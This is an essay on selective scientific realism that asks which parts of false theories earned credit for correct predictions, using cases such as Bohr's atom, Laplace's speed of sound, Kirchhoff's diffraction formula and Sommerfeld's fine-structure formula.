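In the calculation for the unchecked claim, the source was either reliable about both questions or unreliable about both. Suppose instead that its reliability on the checkable kind of question is independent of its reliability on the other kind, with a probability of 0.5 for each. A right answer still raises the first probability to 0.75, but the second stays at 0.5. The right answer therefore no longer supports the unchecked claim, whose probability stays at 0.70.

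Reliability on one kind of question can also be partial evidence of reliability on another. Suppose a source that is reliable on the first kind has a 0.8 probability of being reliable on the second, and an unreliable one has a 0.2 probability. After one right answer, the probability that the source is reliable on the second kind is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The probability of the unchecked claim rises to 0.76, an increase a little over half as large as in the original example.

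Sometimes it is more realistic to assume that a source's reliability on one subject is independent of its reliability on another. Isaac Newton's success with planetary orbits gives us good reason to take his other work on mechanics seriously, but very little reason to trust his chronology of the ancient world, which moved many events centuries later. Bovens and Hartmann require only that the facts used for calibration be "roughly of the same nature" as the unchecked one. That requirement doesn't specify how similar the facts must be, and most disputes about a track record will be about that similarity.

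Unreliable sources also tend to repeat the same mistake, which a model of random readings can't represent. Claveau criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model for this simplification in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Radiocarbon dating, for example, makes sea shells look several hundred years too old unless the archaeologist corrects for the old carbon in sea water. A laboratory that forgot this correction could date any number of wooden beams correctly and still get every shell wrong.

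The pessimistic induction can also be read as an argument about track records. Supporters of caloric and the ether were often right about what experiments would show and wrong about what heat and light are. If these are different kinds of question, a good record on the first may be poor evidence of reliability on the second. A realist who wants to believe a whole theory because of its predictions must show that the two kinds of reliability go together, and Laudan's cases are evidence that they often don't. Credit by dependence avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a theory's successful and untested claims to be equally trustworthy, but it supports only the claims that a prediction needed.

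The chemist's correct melting point can support the model's claim about the crystal structure in either of two ways. If the model used that claim to work out the melting point, the measurement supports the claim because the result depended on it. If it didn't, the measurement supports the claim only insofar as models that are right about melting points are usually right about crystal structures too, and the chemist can learn that only by checking answers to both kinds of question.

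## Tests for whether a claim did the work

A selective realist who credits the claims a prediction depended on needs a test to identify them. Philosophers have proposed at least seven such tests. Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets for “Selective” Scientific Realism?*, warns that a test may credit nearly everything the scientists believed, including the ether, or so little that only the observations remain.

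### Claims that scientists used

Kitcher's test is whether scientists used a claim in the reasoning that produced the success. The claim that the ether exists fails this test, and Kitcher called such background claims presuppositional posits. Siméon Poisson derived the bright spot from Fresnel's account of how light waves add up and cancel out, without using any property of the ether.

The word "used" is a problem because scientists use many claims on the way to a discovery. Lyons argues that a realist who credits the claims that led to a success must credit all of them, including mystical beliefs, weak analogies and mistakes in calculation. His main example is Johannes Kepler, who argued in 1609 that the sun spins in the same direction as the planets orbit, and faster than any of them orbits. Kepler reasoned that the sun pushes the planets along with rays that sweep round as it turns. No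 such rays exist, but two or three years later astronomers saw sunspots moving across the sun and concluded that it does spin.

The rays were a premise of Kepler's argument, so they earn credit under Kitcher's test. A realist can reply that the success was too easy to earn them much credit. The sun either spins or it doesn't, and if it does, the natural guess is that it spins in the direction the planets orbit. Lyons goes further and credits the rays with the success of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because they helped Kepler find the laws, and with some of Newton's successes, because Newton relied on the laws. By that standard, a dream could earn credit. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the structure's success is not evidence for anything in the dream. A useful test has to examine the argument for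 a prediction, not how someone thought of it.

### Claims that nobody could replace

Psillos asked whether the derivation could do without a claim. His test applies to a hypothesis H that entails a prediction P when combined with other hypotheses, H′, and auxiliary assumptions, A. H is indispensable if it meets two conditions:

1. H′ and A do not entail P on their own.
2. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ and A can replace H in the derivation of P without loss.

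If any replacement were allowed, no hypothesis would pass the test, because anyone can write P into a replacement. Psillos therefore suggested that a replacement should "be independently motivated, non ad hoc, potentially explanatory, etc."

Lyons objects that condition 2 has nothing to do with credit. If H produced the prediction, it did so whether or not something else could have. A footballer who scores deserves credit for the goal even if a substitute would also have scored.

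Lyons also finds the word "available" too vague to apply. Psillos doesn't say whether a replacement must be available when scientists propose the theory, when they derive the prediction, when they confirm it, or later. He also doesn't say whether the replacement may sacrifice the theory's other successes. If "available" means available at the time, a hypothesis could pass merely because nobody had looked for an alternative, and scientists seldom look for alternatives to a part of a theory that is working well. Lyons adds that Psillos never applies the test to the historical cases in his own book.

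The objection about credit is weaker than it looks. A realist wants to know what a success is evidence for, and that depends partly on which other hypotheses could have replaced the one used. If several incompatible hypotheses would all have led to P, P gives no reason to prefer one of them to the others.

The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. Peters considers what would happen if "available" covered everything that follows from H. A realist could then replace Fresnel's claims about the ether with his claims about waves, and replace those with the observations they predict, so almost every hypothesis would be dispensable.

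### Properties that made the difference

In a 2007 book, Anjan Chakravartty applied the distinction to properties. Detection properties cause our instruments to respond, and auxiliary properties are whatever else a theory attributes to the same thing. For example, when physicists measured how much light a sheet of glass reflects, they detected something about light, but the stiffness of the ether was an auxiliary property.

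To apply this test, we have to know which property an instrument responds to, and people who hold a false theory can be wrong about that. Supporters of caloric thought that thermometers responded to caloric, so they would have called its density a detection property. Chakravartty can answer that they should have attributed to heat only what the readings required, but then we need a way to tell what the readings required.

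Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, proposes believing in the properties responsible for a theory's success. These are often "multiply realised", meaning that different things can have them. A key opens a lock because of its shape, which brass and steel keys can share, so someone who mistakes a steel key for a brass one can still predict that it will open the lock. In the same way, a derivation about the ether could succeed because of a property that the electromagnetic field really has.

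The difficulty is deciding how general the property should be. "Having a shape that fits the lock" is informative, but "having whatever it takes to open the lock" is true of every working key and doesn't explain why it works.

### Outside or inside the derivation

Vickers separates two questions that the earlier tests had conflated: whether a claim belongs to the derivation at all, and how much of the claim the derivation needs. He illustrates the first with the history of the telescope.

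A simple glass lens bends blue light more than red, so early telescopes showed bright objects with coloured fringes. People don't see such fringes with the naked eye. Light entering the eye passes through a lens and through fluids that bend it by different amounts, and some eighteenth-century opticians supposed that this made the colours cancel out.

Following the idea that the eye cancels colours, Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond each combined a convex lens with a concave one. Using two kinds of glass, crown and flint, let them remove the colour fringes and keep the magnification. With only one kind, removing the fringes would also have removed the magnification. But they were wrong about the eye, which doesn't cancel the colours. People see no fringes because the brain compensates for them.

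The opticians got the idea for their lens from the eye, but Vickers argues that their claim about the eye played no part in the derivation. They designed the lens by working out how light would behave in two kinds of glass, and a close copy of the eye would have failed. The success of the lens is therefore no evidence for their theory of the eye.

This answer depends on how we describe the success. If the success was the prediction that some double lens would remove the fringes, it followed directly from the claim about the eye, so the derivation did use that claim. Vickers replies that this prediction is as vague as Velikovsky's, because any of a great many lenses would have confirmed it. This reply seems too quick, because Newton had concluded that no combination of lenses could remove the fringes, and many opticians believed him, so it was risky to predict otherwise.

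The boundary can also move because scientists leave many assumptions unstated, and adding one of them may connect an outside claim to the prediction. Vickers acknowledges this problem, and Peters considers it serious because there are indefinitely many ways to derive the same result.

The realist has a better reply about the lens, and it works wherever we draw the boundary. The prediction needed only part of the claim about the eye, that two transparent materials can cancel each other's colours and still focus light, and that part was true.

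### Weaker claims that would have sufficed

The overloaded lift, which Vickers borrows from Saatsi, is the simplest example of a claim that contains more than a prediction needs. The claim "the load is 50 kg too heavy" contributed to the prediction, because the prediction needed some claim about the load. But it contributed only because it entails that the load is too heavy.

Vickers turns this into a general test. A success does not support a claim if the claim contributed to a step only because it entails a weaker claim that, combined with the other assumptions, would have been enough for that step. He limits the test to steps that combine several assumptions, because when a step has only one, the weakest sufficient assumption is the conclusion itself.

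The test also gives Psillos's word "available" a definite meaning. An available replacement for H is a weaker claim contained in H. Scientists who believed H were already committed to that claim when they made the prediction, so it doesn't matter whether anyone had thought of a rival hypothesis.

In 2013 Vickers hoped to reduce each claim to the smallest part that would still yield the prediction, and to believe that part. In 2016 he argued that a realist who faces a historical counterexample has to show only that the success didn't support the false claim, and doesn't need to know what it did support. This makes realism easier to defend against Laudan but gives much less guidance about what to believe.

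Vickers's main scientific example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in certain permitted orbits. Modern quantum mechanics has no such orbits, but the model made an extremely accurate prediction about helium. *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (Vickers 2012) sets out the derivation, roughly as follows.

1. An electron in an atom can have only certain energies, −hR/n², where n is a whole number, h is Planck's constant and R is a constant still to be found.
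2. When the electron drops from level a to a lower level b, the atom emits light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by h, or R(1/b² − 1/a²).
3. When n is large, this frequency must agree with the older physics, in which a circling electron emits light at the frequency of its orbit.

For a drop from level n + 1 to level n, step 2 gives a frequency of about 2R/n³ when n is large. Setting this equal to the orbital frequency gives

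R = 2π²mZ²e⁴/h³

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and Z is the charge on the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen and 2 for helium.

Bohr had chosen the energies in step 1 to fit a known formula for hydrogen's spectral lines, the particular frequencies of light it emits. The pattern of those lines was therefore no evidence for his theory, but the value of R was, and his calculation came within 1 per cent of the measured value. The theory also implied that ionised helium, which has lost one of its two electrons, would emit lines in the same pattern with R four times as large.

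Such lines were already known. The astronomer Edward Pickering had observed some of them in a star and attributed them to hydrogen. Alfred Fowler later produced them in the laboratory from a mixture of hydrogen and helium, as Bohr recounted in a letter to *Nature*, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913). Fowler objected that the measured ratio of the two values of R was 4.0016, not 4. Though only 0.04 per cent, the difference was larger than the experimental error.

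Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. In his model the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity, so the formula should contain the reduced mass.

μ = mM/(m + M)

in place of m, where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. The reduced mass is therefore 0.999456m for hydrogen and 0.999863m for helium, and the corrected ratio is

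4 × 0.999863 / 0.999456 = 4.00163

Bohr's calculated value agreed with the measurement to five figures. Einstein remarked, "The theory of Bohr must then be right." The following year Fowler reversed the calculation and used the spectra to find that the hydrogen nucleus was 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, give or take 12.

Einstein's conclusion went too far, because steps 1 and 2 involve only energies. Bohr claimed that the electron follows certain permitted orbits, each with a fixed energy. This entails the weaker claim that the electron can have only certain energies, which is enough for those steps. According to quantum mechanics, Bohr's claim is false but the weaker one is true. Vickers concludes that the helium lines do not support Bohr's claim. He leaves open whether they support the claim about energies or something weaker still, perhaps only the equations.

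Orbits also appear in step 3 and in the correction for the moving nucleus. Vickers raised both difficulties in 2012 and left them for realists to answer. They need an answer because, if a prediction needs five assumptions and one is badly wrong, the truth of the other four doesn't explain why the prediction was correct.

Both difficulties look manageable. Step 3 needs orbital frequencies only when n is large, where they are almost the same as the frequencies quantum mechanics gives for the emitted light. The correction needs only the claim that, in an atom at rest, the electron and the nucleus have equal and opposite momentum. That is enough to replace m with μ in the formula for their kinetic energy. The claim follows from Bohr's picture and still holds in quantum mechanics, although it is much easier to pick out now than it was in 1913.

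### Disjunctions and joint weakening

Vickers's test must rule out a logical trick. Any claim P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is. For example, "the load is too heavy" entails "the load is too heavy or the motor is broken". Either fault would stop a lift, so the longer claim is enough to predict that the lift won't move. If entailment were all that mattered, a realist could show that the lift's failure to move didn't support the claim that the load was too heavy, even if that claim was true. Realists could dismiss any historical counterexample in the same way, and no successful prediction would support any claim.

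One remedy is to adopt a logic that doesn't allow the step from P to "P or Q". Vickers is sympathetic to this but thinks it unnecessary. His test requires not only that the original claim entails the weaker one, but also that it worked because of this entailment. Whoever predicted that the lift wouldn't move was thinking about its load, not its motor, so it would make no sense to attribute the success to a disjunction that someone invented afterwards.

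This reply gives the right answer but doesn't explain "because", and Vickers admits that explaining it would raise difficult questions in metaphysics and logic. Gemes's definition of content parts would exclude the claim about the motor without using that word. But if we treat exact weights as the basic facts, "too heavy" is itself a long disjunction ("1 kg too heavy, or 2 kg too heavy", and so on), and the definition would exclude that too. For now, the test depends on knowing how the person who made the prediction reasoned.

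A related trick replaces P with "everything happens as if P were true". Vickers suggests that "as if" contributes nothing scientifically here, so the only part of the new claim that contributes is P.

Vickers has no solution to another problem, which arises when two claims combine. Suppose someone believes that a lift's load is 650 kg and its limit is 600 kg, and so predicts that the lift won't move. Given the limit, the prediction needs only the claim that the load is over 600 kg. Given the load, it needs only the claim that the limit is under 650 kg. Vickers's test therefore denies support to both of the original claims. But the two weaker claims together are not enough for the prediction, because a lift with a limit of 640 kg could carry a load of 610 kg.

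Vickers describes this problem in a footnote and leaves it for future work. The problem does little harm when only one of the two claims is false, since the realist can weaken that one and keep the other. When both are false, showing how to weaken each separately doesn't explain the success. The realist has to find weaker versions that also work together, and Vickers's test doesn't guarantee that any exist.

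### Rivals and whole theories

In *How to split a theory* (2013), David Harker compared theories with one another instead of analyzing derivations. He proposed crediting the changes that allow a theory to predict what its rivals can't. Hricko, in *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, explains the proposal with Harker's own example, Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom.

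Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil and found that a few bounced off at large angles. Earlier models of the atom couldn't account for this. Rutherford's could, because he put a tiny, heavy nucleus at the centre. He also assumed that the negative charge was spread evenly through the rest of the atom, but this assumption didn't help explain the result. Under Harker's test, only the nucleus gets credit for the explanation. Later physicists kept the nucleus and abandoned the even spread of charge.

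The comparison uses only theories that scientists had at the time, and claims that the rivals share get no credit. But a claim can do better than its rivals without being approximately true. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley predicted that heating a calx (the powdery substance left when a metal burns) in hydrogen would turn it back into metal. He believed that burning metals give off phlogiston and that hydrogen was pure phlogiston, so the calx would regain what it had lost. The experiment worked, and for a few years supporters of the oxygen theory had no good explanation of it. Harker accepts this as a counterexample and challenges his critics to find more. Hricko argues that four other historical cases are also counterexamples.

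Peters instead asks how much of a theory's whole success a claim accounts for. His slogan is that we should "get out more than we put in". We start with the theory's confirmed observations and add any claim that entails more of them than scientists needed to construct it. We then repeat this with more general claims until no others qualify.

In Fresnel's case, the equations for how much light a surface reflects and the laws of polarization pass the test. The claim that light is a transverse wave, which vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, passes at the next stage because it unifies the laws already accepted. The ether fails because it adds no confirmed predictions. If physicists had found that the measured speed of light varies with the observer's motion, as the ether theory implied, the ether would have passed too.

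Peters concedes that a general claim rarely entails any observations by itself, so in practice we have to judge whole groups of claims, including the auxiliary assumptions. It is also hard to measure how much a claim entails, since a universal law covers infinitely many possible observations. And replacing P with the pair "Q" and "if Q, then P" makes an arbitrary claim Q look essential, a trick similar to the one in Park's example of Lassie and the rain in Seoul. Peters has no formal way to exclude such replacements, and replies that every other account of evidence has the same problem.

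His criterion credits some claims that a test of single derivations would miss. Brownian motion, the random jiggling of pollen grains in water, is evidence that matter consists of small particles that collide. The fixed proportions in which chemicals combine are evidence that matter consists of units that join together. Deriving either result doesn't require the claim that the colliding particles and the combining units are the same atoms. A realist who examined each derivation separately, as Vickers does, would therefore treat that claim as surplus, although it is one of the most important in science.

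The claim can still pass Vickers's test if we also count agreement between results as a success. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen, based on phenomena as different as Brownian motion, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. They all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Physicists could predict this agreement only by assuming that the same atoms caused all these phenomena.

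## The tests applied to heat, diffraction and the hydrogen spectrum

Pierre-Simon Laplace, Gustav Kirchhoff and Arnold Sommerfeld each derived an accurate result using claims that physicists now reject. If selective realism is right, someone should be able to show that none of these derivations needed the false claims.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a series of compressions, and Newton calculated its speed from the air's pressure P and density ρ:

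v = √(P/ρ)

At 0°C, normal atmospheric pressure is about 101,300 pascals and the density of air is 1.293 kg per cubic metre. With these values, Newton's formula gives a speed of sound of 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton knew that his figure was too low. The third edition of his *Principia* adds a higher figure, which Acoustics Today (2009) attributes to a "specious correction" for the size of air molecules. Newton chose that correction to fit the measurements.

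His formula assumes that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it. In that case, raising the density by 1 per cent raises the pressure by 1 per cent. But compression warms air, and in a sound wave it happens too fast for the heat to escape. The pressure therefore rises by 1.4 per cent, and the stiffer air carries sound faster:

v = √(γP/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. It is about 1.4, and multiplying 280 by √1.4 gives 331.

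Laplace announced this correction in 1816 and explained it in terms of caloric. Supporters of caloric believed that its particles repelled one another and that it could become latent, meaning that it took up space in a body without affecting a thermometer. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, Laplace argued roughly as follows.

1. When we heat air at constant pressure, only part of the caloric raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent and makes the air expand.
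2. When we compress the air again, the latent caloric comes out and warms it.
3. Each vibration of a sound wave is too short for this heat to spread.
4. The compressed air therefore pushes back harder than Newton supposed, and sound travels faster by a factor of √γ.

Steps 3 and 4 are still good physics. Steps 1 and 2 describe real effects but give the wrong cause. The extra heat supplies the energy to push back the surroundings as the air expands, rather than staying hidden in the air. Compressing the air puts energy back in.

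Psillos used the caloric theory as one of his main examples. In the PhilArchive summary of his 1994 study, he says that the laws of heat measurement and of adiabatic change (change too quick for heat to escape) "were independent of the assumption that heat is a material substance". Vickers's test supports him, because Laplace's claim about latent caloric contributed only by entailing that quick compression warms air, and that weaker claim is true.

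Chang (2003) disagrees, arguing in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to caloric theory's successes. Laplace's paper certainly relies on those beliefs, but this shows only that he used them, which a selective realist can accept.

Chang's other objection is harder to answer. According to *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012), he argues that whatever survived from the caloric theory was only phenomenological, meaning that it concerned what people can observe. This seems right about the speed of sound. Anyone with a thermometer can check that quick compression warms air, and experimenters can measure γ. Someone who believed nothing about unobservable things could accept both, so this success gives a realist very little to believe about such things.

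Votsis and Schurz reply that later physics kept more of what explained the theory's other successes. Supporters of caloric explained why bodies expand when heated by saying that more caloric means more repulsion between its particles, which pushes the body outwards. Physicists now say that more heat means faster molecules, which also push harder. In both explanations, more heat produces a stronger, unobservable push inside the body and so a larger volume. This shared claim preserves a little of the caloric theory, but not much, and it isn't true of all bodies, since water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C.

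Stanford objects that the supporters of caloric would not have divided their theory as Psillos does. Lavoisier wrote that it was "difficult to conceive of these phenomena" unless they came from a real, material substance. If he couldn't tell that his theory's success didn't depend on caloric, we may be no better at judging which parts of our own theories matter to their success. *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* (Cañas, 2025) argues that ordinary standards of good history can settle the dispute over what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black thought about the material nature of heat. Their opinions matter to Stanford's objection, but they don't determine what Laplace's derivation needed.

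### Two errors in Laplace's number

Laplace's formula is easier for a realist to explain than the first value he calculated from it. In 1816 he had no direct measurement of γ, so he derived it from an experiment by Delaroche and Bérard. They had cooled two equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at normal pressure and one at 1.36 times normal pressure. The compressed air gave off 1.24 times as much heat.

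Laplace assumed that the heat contained in air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume, and calculated that γ, the ratio of air's specific heats, was 0.36 divided by 0.24, or 1.5. Newton's formula gives the speed of sound at 6°C as 282 metres per second, and multiplying by √1.5 raises this to about 346. Members of the French Academy had measured 337. Laplace wrote that such a small difference "unarguably establishes" that latent heat explained Newton's error.

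By modern standards, both the measurement and the assumption were wrong. At 1.36 times the pressure, the same volume holds 1.36 times as much air, so the air should have given off 1.36 times as much heat. A gas also doesn't contain a definite amount of heat, because it can take in energy as heat and give it out as work. If Delaroche and Bérard had measured correctly, Laplace's method would have given 0.36 divided by 0.36, which is 1, and so no correction to Newton's speed. Laplace came within 3 per cent of the measured speed because the two errors offset each other.

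No weaker version of Laplace's assumption explains his success, since the method fails with the right data. A realist has to call the success luck, which is believable here because Laplace knew what answer he needed and was looking for data that would produce it. He wrote that he had been "fortunate enough to find" them. Taking the square root of γ also roughly halves the effect of any percentage error in γ on the result.

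Laplace noted that the measured speed of sound implied a γ of 1.4254, and suggested that this might be the best way to find γ. But the speed could not then be evidence for the formula, which needed an independent measurement of γ. Within a few years Gay-Lussac and Welter measured it at about 1.37, which brings the calculated speed within about 1 per cent of the true one. This later result is good evidence for the formula, while the 1816 figure provides almost no evidence.

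The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell also judged the formula separately from the theory behind it. He wrote that Laplace's corrected speed of sound agreed closely with the best earlier experiments and that more exact ones confirmed it. But he found no "unexpected confirmation" of Laplace's caloric theory of gases, and complained that it needed nearly as many assumptions as there were laws to explain.

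Some of the apparent break between old and new theories of heat may be only a change of vocabulary. Myrvold (2019) asks what we would now say if physicists had kept the word "caloric", and argues that dropping a word can hide what two theories have in common. But Laplace treated caloric as something that a gas stores and later releases, and physicists would have had to give up that idea even if they had kept the word.

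### Kirchhoff's screen

When light passes through a small hole in a screen, it spreads out and forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. In the 1880s Kirchhoff found a formula for this pattern. He started from a theorem about waves. To calculate the light at a point P, it is enough to know the light's amplitude (the strength and phase of the wave) and how fast it is changing at every point of an imaginary surface around P. Kirchhoff ran this surface along the back of the screen and made two assumptions:

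1. Directly behind the solid part of the screen, the amplitude and its rate of change are both zero.
2. In the hole, the light is exactly as it would be if the screen were not there.

Only the hole then contributes, and the amplitude at P is

U(P) = (1/4π) ∫ [U · ∂/∂n(e^(iks)/s) − (e^(iks)/s) · ∂U/∂n] dA

The integral adds up contributions from every point in the hole. For each point, U is the amplitude there, s is the distance to P, ∂/∂n is the rate of change in the direction straight through the hole, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. By the second assumption, U in the hole is Ke^(ikr)/r, where r is the distance from the lamp and K depends on the lamp's brightness. Squaring the size of the result gives the brightness at P. Vickers calls the match with experiment "phenomenally accurate".

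Kirchhoff's assumptions are not accurate at all. Computer calculations from Maxwell's equations show that the light in the hole differs greatly from what he assumed, because the screen disturbs it. His first assumption is also impossible. If a light wave and its rate of change are both zero on any patch of a surface, the wave must be zero everywhere beyond it, so his assumptions taken literally imply that no light gets through.

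In 2011 Saatsi and Vickers presented Kirchhoff's derivation of the diffraction pattern as a case that selective realism could not handle. They argued that the prediction was impressive enough to justify belief in the claims used to derive it, yet one claim that plainly took part in the derivation was "wildly wrong". Vickers withdrew the argument two years later, because Kirchhoff had specified the amplitude and its rate of change at every point in the hole, and the pattern might depend on only some of that information. Selective realism therefore implies that part of what Kirchhoff assumed is enough to derive the pattern and is at least roughly true, which physicists can check.

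The physicist Geoffrey Brooker seemed to have found such a part in 2008. The light across a slit can be treated as a sum of broad and fine ripples. The finest die out very close to the slit, and only the broader ones carry light to a distant wall. Kirchhoff could therefore be badly wrong about the finest ripples and still predict the pattern on the wall.

Vickers doesn't accept this as a realist explanation, because he thinks the ripples are only a mathematical convenience. Suppose a car weighs K/3. We can also write its weight as K/2 − K/4 + K/8 − K/16 and so on, but that doesn't mean parts of the car have negative weight. In the same way, Kirchhoff made claims about the light in the hole, not about ripples, so the fine ripples don't count as an idle part of his theory.

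This objection seems too strict. Vickers's own test requires only a weaker claim that follows from the original one, and the weaker claim doesn't have to describe a separate physical object. The strength of a ripple is a kind of weighted average of the light across the slit. It follows from Kirchhoff's description of the light as a class's average mark follows from a list of marks, and an average can be right even if many of the marks are wrong.

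Brooker's explanation has a different weakness because it comes close to repeating the prediction. The broad ripples determine the pattern on the wall, so saying that Kirchhoff got them right adds little to saying that he got the pattern right. We still need to know why such a poor description of the light had the right averages. For a hole many wavelengths wide, part of the answer is probably that the screen's edges badly disturb only the light near them, but this explains less for a slit only a few wavelengths wide.

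Lord Rayleigh and Sommerfeld later showed that, for a flat screen, Kirchhoff needed to assume only the amplitude in the hole or its rate of change, not both, to calculate the pattern. Using only one of them removes the contradiction and gives almost the same result for light that bends by a small angle. So part of what Kirchhoff assumed was idle, but that doesn't show that the rest was true. Vickers calls whether the rest was true a complex technical problem and leaves it open. Kirchhoff's theory is therefore no longer a clear counterexample to selective realism, but it doesn't yet support it either.

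### Sommerfeld's orbits

Vickers considers Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen a much greater threat to selective realism than Bohr's prediction about helium. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found that hydrogen's red spectral line is really two lines very close together. Bohr's model gave only one. In 1916 Sommerfeld explained the pair by making two changes to Bohr's model.

First, he allowed the electron to move in ellipses as well as circles. For each of Bohr's levels n, he numbered the possible orbits with a second whole number, k, which runs from 1 for the longest ellipse to n for the circle. Second, he applied Einstein's special theory of relativity, which makes a fast electron harder to accelerate. An electron in a long ellipse speeds up as it swings past the nucleus, so the effect is strongest there. The ellipse slowly rotates, and the electron's energy changes slightly. To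 a very good approximation, the energy is

E = −(hR/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where α is a constant of about 1/137. When n is 2, the orbits with k = 1 and k = 2 differ in energy by one part in 75,000. This splits hydrogen's red line, which has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, by about 0.016 nanometres. Friedrich Paschen measured similar splittings in ionised helium that year, and they agreed with Sommerfeld's theory.

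In Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, the electron has no orbit but has spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Yet Dirac's theory leads to the same formula for the energy levels, except that k becomes j + ½, where j measures the electron's total angular momentum, including spin.

A realist can't explain this by saying that spin makes little difference. Relativistic quantum mechanics without spin gives a similar formula, with l + ½ in place of k, where l is a whole number starting from zero. For n = 2, this formula gives a splitting more than two and a half times the correct value.

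| Theory | Numbers in place of k when n = 2 | Splitting, compared with Sommerfeld's |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld's orbits, no spin | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Quantum mechanics with relativity, no spin | ½ and 1½ | 2.67 |
| Dirac's theory, with spin | 1 and 2 | 1 |

Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancelled out. His rule for orbits gave integers where a correct theory without spin gives half-integers, and he left out spin, which turns the half-integers back into integers.

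Vickers worried in 2012 that Sommerfeld's derivation relied heavily on the effects of relativity on the electron's path, which have no place in the modern theory. A realist could replace Bohr's orbits with a weaker claim about energies because Bohr's derivation mostly used the energies. But Sommerfeld calculated the effect of relativity from the shape of the path and the electron's speed along it, so his calculation can't be done without a path.

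Vickers himself argued in a 2020 article, *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, that enough of the relevant structure carried over from Sommerfeld's theory to Dirac's to explain Sommerfeld's success. Some of this shared structure is easy to identify. Both theories apply the relativistic relation between energy and momentum to an electron that the nucleus attracts with the same force, and both allow angular momentum to change only in whole steps. These claims are true, or nearly so, and they account for the form of the formula and the tiny size of the splitting.

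They don't account for the exact agreement, because the theory without spin shares them and gets the splitting wrong. Sommerfeld was lucky to have integers where he might have had half-integers, but given everything else he had right, this was more like winning a coin toss than a miracle. The success was also less complete than the identical formulas suggest. Sommerfeld's methods failed for neutral helium, which has two electrons. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that two hydrogen energy levels that are equal in Dirac's formula differ by about a tenth of the splitting.

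### The longer list

In 2013 Vickers collected twenty cases in which a false theory or assumption led to a correct prediction, many of them from earlier work by Lyons. Besides the three in this section, they include phlogiston, Fresnel's ether, Bohr's helium lines, the colour-free telescope, Kepler's spinning sun, Velikovsky's Venus and the Titius–Bode rule. Some of the others come from biology and twentieth-century physics.

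| Source of the prediction | Idea that scientists rejected | What proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Johann Meckel, 1811 | A vital force directs the growth of embryos | Human embryos have gill slits at one stage |
| August Weismann, late nineteenth century | Body cells receive different parts of the hereditary material | Sex cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material |
| Hendrik Lorentz, 1890s | Electrons move through an ether | An electron's mass increases with its speed |
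| Paul Dirac, around 1930 | Empty space is a sea of particles, and a hole in it behaves like a particle | The positron exists |
| Steady-state cosmologists, 1950s and 1960s | The universe has always looked much the same | About a quarter of ordinary matter is helium |
| S-matrix theorists, 1960s | No particle is elementary | The pomeron exists |

Vickers examined three of the twenty cases in detail in that paper. Counting other work he cites, philosophers had looked closely at about twelve. The rest had mostly received a short argument that the case did or didn't look difficult. On Weismann, for example, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis objected that Stanford had not shown the working posits to be false, and Vickers replied that no realist had shown them to be true. Close study doesn't always help the realist. Thomas Pashby examined Dirac's positron in 2012 and concluded that it is a serious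 challenge to realism.

We can't use the list to estimate how often success misleads, because Vickers and Lyons chose cases that looked bad for realism, but we can use it to check whether there are successes that selective realists can't explain. *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism* (Lyons 2016) adds a mixed group of candidates from astronomy.

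The discovery of Neptune is one example. Le Verrier's estimate of the planet's mass was twice the true value, and Adams's was nearly three times. But they also put it too far away, and a heavy planet at a greater distance can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby. Both men had chosen the mass and orbit together to match the motion of Uranus, so the errors did not cancel by luck. Their success needed only the true claim that something beyond Uranus was pulling it in a certain direction.

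In 1801, Johann von Soldner treated light as a stream of particles with mass and predicted that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight. The light does bend, but by about twice as much as he calculated, so his success is much less impressive than Einstein's.

Willem de Sitter's model of the universe is a harder case. In 1917 he described a universe with no matter and predicted that light from very distant objects would look redder. Edwin Hubble cited this effect in 1929 when he reported that more distant galaxies have redder light. But de Sitter had said that the reddening would only look like a sign that the galaxies were moving away, and he later denied that his model was even an approximation to the real universe. A realist can point out that his equations, written in different coordinates, describe an expanding universe, and that de Sitter misunderstood them.

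Lyons also counts idealisations as false claims. When Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations in 1916, he treated the sun as a perfect sphere that doesn't rotate, with no planets or other stars around it. Physicists used his solution to calculate the bending of starlight. His assumptions are strictly false, but the sun is very nearly a sphere and rotates slowly, so they are close enough to the truth for that calculation. Realists have always said "approximately true" with this sort of case in mind.

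In *Contemporary Scientific Realism*, a 2021 collection edited by Lyons and Vickers, the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri discusses another case. John Nicholson explained the light of nebulae by proposing chemical elements that don't exist, yet he correctly predicted a new line in the spectrum of the Orion nebula.

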